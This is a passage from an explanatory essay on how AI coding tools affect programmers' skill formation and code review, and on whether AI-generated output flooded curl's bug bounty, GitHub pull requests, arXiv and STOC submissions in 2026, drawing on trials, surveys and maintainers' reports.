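The best evidence on learning comes from a randomized trial by two Anthropic researchers, Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). They recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had coded for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a database reply.

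1. Everyone did a short warm-up exercise without AI.
2. They then had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. One was a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the other was a function that fetches records and copes with missing ones. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write both solutions in full. The rest had only the instructions and web search.
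3. Everyone took a 14-question quiz about Trio without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but chance could easily explain that. Those without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so the trial gives no sign that only novices learn less with AI.

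People without AI probably learned more because they ran into more errors, a median of three against one in the AI group. Some errors were mistyped names, but others came from using Trio incorrectly, such as calling a function without waiting for its result. Fixing those required understanding the concepts that the quiz tested.

The people with AI trailed the other group least on questions about reading code and most on debugging. The small gap in reading fits Karpathy's distinction, but a reviewer also needs debugging skills to notice when code is wrong and work out why.

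Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
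| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then questioned it about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. The two best scorers had let the assistant write their code, so delegating doesn't necessarily prevent learning. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so the ones who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with.

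People who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored about the same on the quiz as people who pasted it. So if Karpathy's advice to rebuild nanochat without copying and pasting works, it is probably because students have to work out the program, not because they type it.

The trial measured one hour of work with a chat assistant that is now old. Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, so they had little reason to learn Trio. An employee who expects to use a library for years may try harder to learn it. But Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, because writing a question for a chat assistant takes some thought.

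Studies outside programming give stronger evidence that the way people use AI matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. One group practised with ordinary GPT-4 and later scored 17% lower than a control group on an exam without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and showed no detectable loss. The researchers assigned the versions, so better students choosing hints can't explain the difference.

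AI can also help people learn. In a supervised study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, which Fan also describes, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, mainly among people who had asked for explanations. Those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

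### Students who have little to forget

Karpathy had programmed for about two decades before he started delegating. A beginner doesn't have that experience to rely on when reviewing an agent's work.

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 first-year computer science students three small programming tasks in C. The students were taking the first course of their degree or had recently finished it. Some could use ChatGPT, and the others ordinary web search. Afterwards, the students answered ten questions about the tasks from memory, and they answered the same questions again two days later.

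| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code they considered their own | 45% | 81% |

Both groups forgot very little in two days. The students with ChatGPT remembered less because they had learned less at the start. The questions covered general concepts and details of the students' own solutions, so the scores don't show how well either group could write a new program.

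Balepur and colleagues tested something close to that. Their students built a small web game with either an agent or a chatbot, then had 20 minutes to extend it without the agent by adding a new way to win, colors for the players' symbols and a reset button. The agent group began with better code but did not do much better at extending it. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

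How students used the agent also seemed to matter. Those who accepted its changes file by file correctly answered 78% of the questions about their code, compared with 62% for those who accepted them automatically. The first group also knew more about web programming beforehand, which may explain some of the gap. Even they understood their code less well than the average chatbot user. One student asked, "What's the point of learning all this", since AI could build it anyway.

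These students may learn the same things later, at work. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) raises the worry that AI takes over the tasks junior developers used to practise on. It cites research by Feng, Yun and Wang, who found that juniors swung between relying too much on AI and cautiously avoiding it, and that company policy influenced their habits more than personal preference did. An employer who wants future reviewers may therefore have to set aside work for juniors to do themselves.

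### Judging code

A programmer can understand one program poorly and still be a good judge of code in general. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people overlooked more planted errors in code they had written with a chat model, and those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less. But this measures how familiar they were with that code. Showing that delegation makes people worse reviewers would require testing them on unfamiliar code before and after a long period of delegating.

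Surveys suggest that code reviews often fail, whatever the reviewer's ability. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh. All but one had accepted AI-generated code that later proved to have a subtle bug, and 93% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards. Most programmers could probably say something similar about a colleague's code, and the answers don't show how often these things happen. Developers who read code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. Having written the code and sharing conventions within the team both predicted how well developers understood it, but seniority didn't.

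In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, Addy Osmani accepts Karpathy's distinction between reading and writing code, but thinks that past some point review becomes a formality. He cites a survey in which only 48% of developers consistently checked AI-assisted code before committing it. Someone who has stopped reading code gets no practice at reviewing it, so the reading ability Karpathy is counting on could fade too.

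### Losing an ability one already had

None of these experiments measured the slow loss that Karpathy described. Some evidence suggests that programmers get less practice. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that with AI they read documentation less often, used the debugger less and spent less effort breaking problems into parts. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time and found a modest shift towards checking code. Both studies relied on engineers' own accounts of their work and didn't test their skills.

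Less practice plausibly leads to some loss of skill. Oertel and colleagues cite work by Dahmani and Bohbot that linked habitual use of satellite navigation to worse spatial memory. For programmers, though, the evidence is mainly personal reports like Karpathy's. He may well be right about himself, since he said in March that he had hardly typed a line of code since December. But he gave no example of something he could no longer write, and such impressions warrant caution because developers have badly misjudged their own speed.

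Some programmers now deliberately practise writing code. Boykis (2026) had "a brain fog" after working with an agent and began writing the first version of a program by hand. The agent reviews it, and Boykis goes through its comments and makes the changes manually. This maintains the ability to write and judge code, but it gives up much of the time an agent could save.

The programmer Geoffrey Litt gives a reason for programmers to understand their code even if agents never make mistakes. In a talk that Willison (2026) quotes, Litt argues that people need a rich set of concepts to think creatively about where a project should go next. Without them, a person's "ability to participate in the project is meaningfully limited". On this view, the shop's programmer should know how her program works so that she can come up with ideas for it as well as catch errors.

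### Following experienced programmers for a year

Existing records are unlikely to show whether programmers who delegate lose the ability to write code. Competitive programming sites rate their users, so skill is easier to track there than in most jobs. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a difference in how newer and older groups of competitors practise, but could not establish that AI had caused it.

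A trial would need people who already program well and use agents every day. Barring half of them from using agents for a year would probably fail, because METR struggled to find developers willing to give up AI on even half of their tasks. Researchers could instead assign people at random to three groups, all free to delegate as much as they liked. The second group would also write code by hand for four hours a week, and the third would also ask the agent questions about the code it had written, as the two best scorers in Shen and Tamkin's trial did.

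Everyone would take three tests at the start, after six months and after a year:

| Possible effect | Test without AI |
|---|---|
| Forgetting syntax | Write a small program in a familiar language, first from memory and then with a manual |
| Failing to learn | Fix a fault in code that uses a library their team adopted during the year |
| Judging code less well | Review 20 unfamiliar changes, half of them with planted mistakes |

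If people do badly from memory but well with the manual, they have mostly forgotten syntax. The library test can't have a true starting score, so researchers would compare the groups only at the later dates. The review test should deduct points for rejecting sound changes, or people could score well by rejecting everything. Someone would also have to supervise the tests, because in Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35% and about 25% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

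People usually improve when they repeat similar tests, which could hide a loss. For writing and reviewing, researchers should therefore compare how much each group changes:

effect of delegating = change in the free-delegation group − change in the hand-coding group

If the first group falls from 80 to 78 points and the second rises from 80 to 84, the effect is −6, although the first group lost only two points.

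The trial would also have to be much larger than Shen and Tamkin's. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, a common rule of thumb is:

people per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. Shen and Tamkin found a *d* of 0.74. A study needs about 29 people per group to reliably detect an effect that large, and theirs had 26. If a year of delegating had an effect of 0.3, each group would need about 178 people, or more than 500 in all.

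At the end, everyone could spend a week coding by hand and take the writing test again. If their scores recovered, the atrophy Karpathy noticed would be a minor inconvenience. It would be more serious if review scores fell among people who delegated freely, because Karpathy relies on his own reviewing to catch the agents' mistakes.

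## Has low-quality AI output flooded GitHub and arXiv?

Karpathy can review what his own agents write, but when people submit agents' work to projects, journals and conferences, someone else has to review it. In his January notes, he predicted that 2026 would be the year of a "slopacolypse" across GitHub, Substack, arXiv, X, Instagram and digital media in general, The Decoder reported. He also expected more "AI hype productivity theater" (staged displays of productivity) alongside real improvements.

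Slop is low-quality material that people produce in bulk with AI, so the prediction is correct only if output both increases and gets worse. Karpathy gave no figure for either.

### Cheap to write, slow to review

GitHub's February 2026 post *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* compares the situation to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. New university students arrived on Usenet every September and had to learn its customs. After 1993, ordinary internet providers brought newcomers all year round.

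Contributing to an open-source project used to take enough effort to put off people who weren't serious. A model can now produce a pull request in seconds. "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not", GitHub wrote. The maintainers, who run the project, have to do the reviewing, though the contributor may get the credit.

Suppose the volunteers on a small project can review 20 pull requests a week. They pick at random, because they can't tell which ones are good until they read them.

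| | Arrive each week | Good ones | Reviewed | Good ones merged | Left unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 15 | 9 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| More, mostly worse | 45 | 12 | 20 | about 5 | 25 |
| More, equally good | 45 | 27 | 20 | 12 | 25 |

In the second row, people submit more good work than before, but the project merges little more than half as much good work as it used to. In the third row, quality hasn't fallen and the project gains three good changes a week. The volunteers have the same growing pile of unread work in both cases, so complaints about being overwhelmed don't show that quality has dropped.

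### curl stops paying for bug reports

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and phones, cars and game consoles all contain copies of it. The project used to pay a bounty to people who reported security flaws. By 2025 many reports were AI-generated nonsense, and each could take hours to check.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and leader, tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. He added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. In January 2026, the month of Karpathy's notes, curl ended the bounty because there was too much slop.

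In March the project returned to HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws. The number of reports doubled again, but the share describing real vulnerabilities returned to its earlier level of about 15% to 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. Nearly every report showed signs of AI.

By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that the quality of the reports was "way higher than ever before". He was spending almost all his days on them, and his wife was worried about his working hours for the first time.

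Only 16% of reports are confirmed as vulnerabilities, but many of the others describe ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026) put ordinary bugs at about 43% of all reports earlier in the year, so well over half of the reports probably led to something worth fixing. He also went through 45 findings from one AI scanner. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. The remaining one was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding described.

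AI tools run by the curl project, or by others on its behalf, led to between 200 and 300 fixes in eight to ten months. A scan with Anthropic's model Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team confirmed only one, of low severity, though the report also described about twenty ordinary bugs well.

Good reports still wore out curl's maintainers, who refused all vulnerability reports in July and used the time to rest and catch up on neglected features and pull requests. Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. In September, someone at Anthropic used the company's new scanner to find a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The October release fixed this and 21 less serious vulnerabilities. Since 26 October, curl has asked people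 to report less serious flaws in public, partly so that outsiders can help assess them.

Curl's experience in 2026 is therefore mostly evidence that the project received too many reports, not that the reports got worse. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only after money, and better models may have improved the reports. Better models probably mattered more, because maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, git and Django described the same trend in an informal poll by Stenberg, and curl's bounty can't have affected the reports they received.

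### GitHub lets projects close the door

On 13 February 2026, GitHub began letting projects turn pull requests off entirely or accept them only from collaborators, people who already have permission to change the code (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). Until then, a public project couldn't permanently refuse pull requests from strangers.

In June GitHub added a less drastic option, a limit on how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once. Pull requests an agent opens for a person count towards that person's limit, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. By the end of the month, maintainers could also stop outsiders from opening issues, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026).

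Some of the projects that tried the limit had received slop. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, quoted in GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, said the limit had "helped us want to review pull requests again", because nobody could open five or ten bad ones at a time. For Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, the number of pull requests could be a problem even when they were good. Homebrew's Mike McQuaid said enthusiastic users had long sent the project many pull requests that each needed nearly the same review, and that AI had sped this up.

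GitHub sells its own coding agent, so it has little reason to exaggerate the trouble agents cause. It acknowledges that the limits can hurt well-meaning first-time contributors most. Someone who would have become a regular maintainer may never get a first pull request read.

The number of pull requests on GitHub has clearly grown. Developers merged about 25 million a month in January 2023 and more than 90 million by June 2026. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026, more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. These figures imply a rise in the total from about 108 million in March to at most 275 million in September. Pull requests without a detected agent also increased, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million, though some surely came from agents GitHub couldn't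 detect.

None of this measures quality. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, against 79% of the rest. That may make them slower to review without making them worse. The large number of merges is weak evidence of useful work. Somebody accepted each change, but people can merge their own pull requests, and someone vibe coding alone may merge everything without looking.

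### How often maintainers accept agents' pull requests

Acceptance rates come closer to measuring quality. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that projects had merged 71% of them. Documentation changes had the highest merge rate, at 84%. Rejected pull requests tended to be larger and to fail more automated checks.

The average combines agents with very different acceptance rates. Almost two-thirds of those pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of 83% for Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot. If Codex's rate was similar in the larger sample, projects merged only about half of the pull requests from the other agents combined.

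Projects also reject many pull requests written by people. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports that projects accepted 82.6% of human pull requests and 55.0% of Copilot's. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that projects merged 78.9% of 199,343 human pull requests for infrastructure code, which sets up servers and networks. Codex's acceptance rate was therefore about the same as people's.

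Copilot's own rate also depends on what one divides by. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* gives it as 43%, not 55%, yet both percentages correspond to about 2,140 merged pull requests:

2,139 / 4,970 ≈ 43%

2,139 / 3,891 ≈ 55%

The lower rate is based on 1,079 more pull requests, presumably ones that nobody had yet accepted or rejected. If so, a project's slow responses lower an agent's rate under this method but not under the other.

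A rejection also doesn't necessarily mean the code was bad. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) argues that merge rates reflect how each project works as well as an agent's ability. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) shows how large this effect can be for changes meant to make software faster. Reviewers approved agents' changes less often than people's, but projects merged approved changes at nearly the same rate, 95% for agents and 96% for people.

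Much of the difference came from changes that no reviewer had approved. Projects merged 61% of these changes when they came from humans, mostly because the authors merged their own, but only 12% when they came from agents. In one project, crewAI, maintainers merged a deletion submitted from a human account, while the same deletion stalled when submitted from a bot account.

But workflow doesn't explain the whole gap. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which pull requests made with Claude Code had a lower merge rate than other pull requests by the same people in the same projects. These people had the same permissions either way, so the agent's work probably needed more correction or attracted more suspicion.

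The studies from January and February provide little evidence about agents released in 2026, and one of the two samples in *Merged, Not Measured* is from the first half of 2025. The studies show that agents' pull requests weren't mostly slop even then. To show that quality fell in 2026, researchers would need the same measurements for this autumn's much larger volume.

### arXiv tightens its rules

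arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Its moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but they don't check whether the results are right.

arXiv's problem also predates Karpathy's prediction. Submissions reached about 24,000 in October 2024, a record at the time. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would no longer take review articles or position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Language models had made such papers quick to write, and the section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, most of them little more than annotated bibliographies. In January 2026, days before Karpathy's notes, arXiv stopped letting newcomers qualify to post just by having a university email address. They now needed an established author to vouch for them,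 or a previous paper on the site.

The October complaint was about the quality and number of papers that report no new results. For research papers, the best evidence is a study by Kusumegi and colleagues in *Science* (2025), which covers preprints up to mid-2024. Researchers on arXiv who appeared to have started using language models posted about a third more papers. More sophisticated prose went with a better chance of publication in papers written without a model, but with a worse chance in papers that probably used one.

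So models had made good writing a less reliable sign of good research. This makes reviewers' work harder even if the average paper is no worse, because they can no longer skim the prose to decide which papers deserve a careful reading. The extra papers may include good ones by people who used to struggle with academic English.

### A theory conference asks for videos

STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, a field whose papers mostly consist of proofs. In November 2026, the public list for its 2027 edition showed 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 for each of the two previous editions. If each paper gets three reviews, reviewers have to write about 5,000 instead of 2,400.

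The program committee had already adopted experimental rules, which it set out in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*. An author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so a careless paper can embarrass its authors even if the committee rejects it. Authors must also supply a video explaining each paper. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

Submissions doubled despite rules that should discourage careless ones. This could still be good for the field, since a tool that helps people prove more theorems should also lead to more papers. The committee said it was worried that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Such a paper may be entirely correct, just as the code Osmani merged worked even though he couldn't explain it three days later. The video tests whether authors can explain their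 work. The number of submissions doesn't show how many authors would fail that test, and neither does STOC's acceptance rate, because a conference with limited space has to reject more good papers when more arrive.

### More flood than slop

Karpathy was right about the volume on GitHub and at STOC, but less clearly right about quality. Slop was a real problem at curl, AutoGPT and arXiv, but curl and arXiv were already acting against it when he made the prediction, so he was partly describing something that was already happening. Of these cases, only curl has a record of quality through much of 2026, and the reports it received improved while their number doubled.

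Low-quality AI output is more likely to have spread on Substack, X and Instagram than on GitHub. A GitHub maintainer can often run a few lines of code to see whether a reported flaw exists, and a pull request has to pass tests. On the other platforms, nobody has to approve a post before it appears, and no test shows whether an essay is worth reading. Without those checks, there is also no acceptance or confirmation rate to show how far low-quality output has spread there.

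Productivity theatre is also hard to count, because it depends on what people pretend. For example, GitHub found that new projects with a configuration file for agents averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. GitHub calls this only a correlation, but a company could present it as an eightfold gain in productivity. METR's two confirmed exaggerators are far too few to show that exaggeration became more common in 2026.
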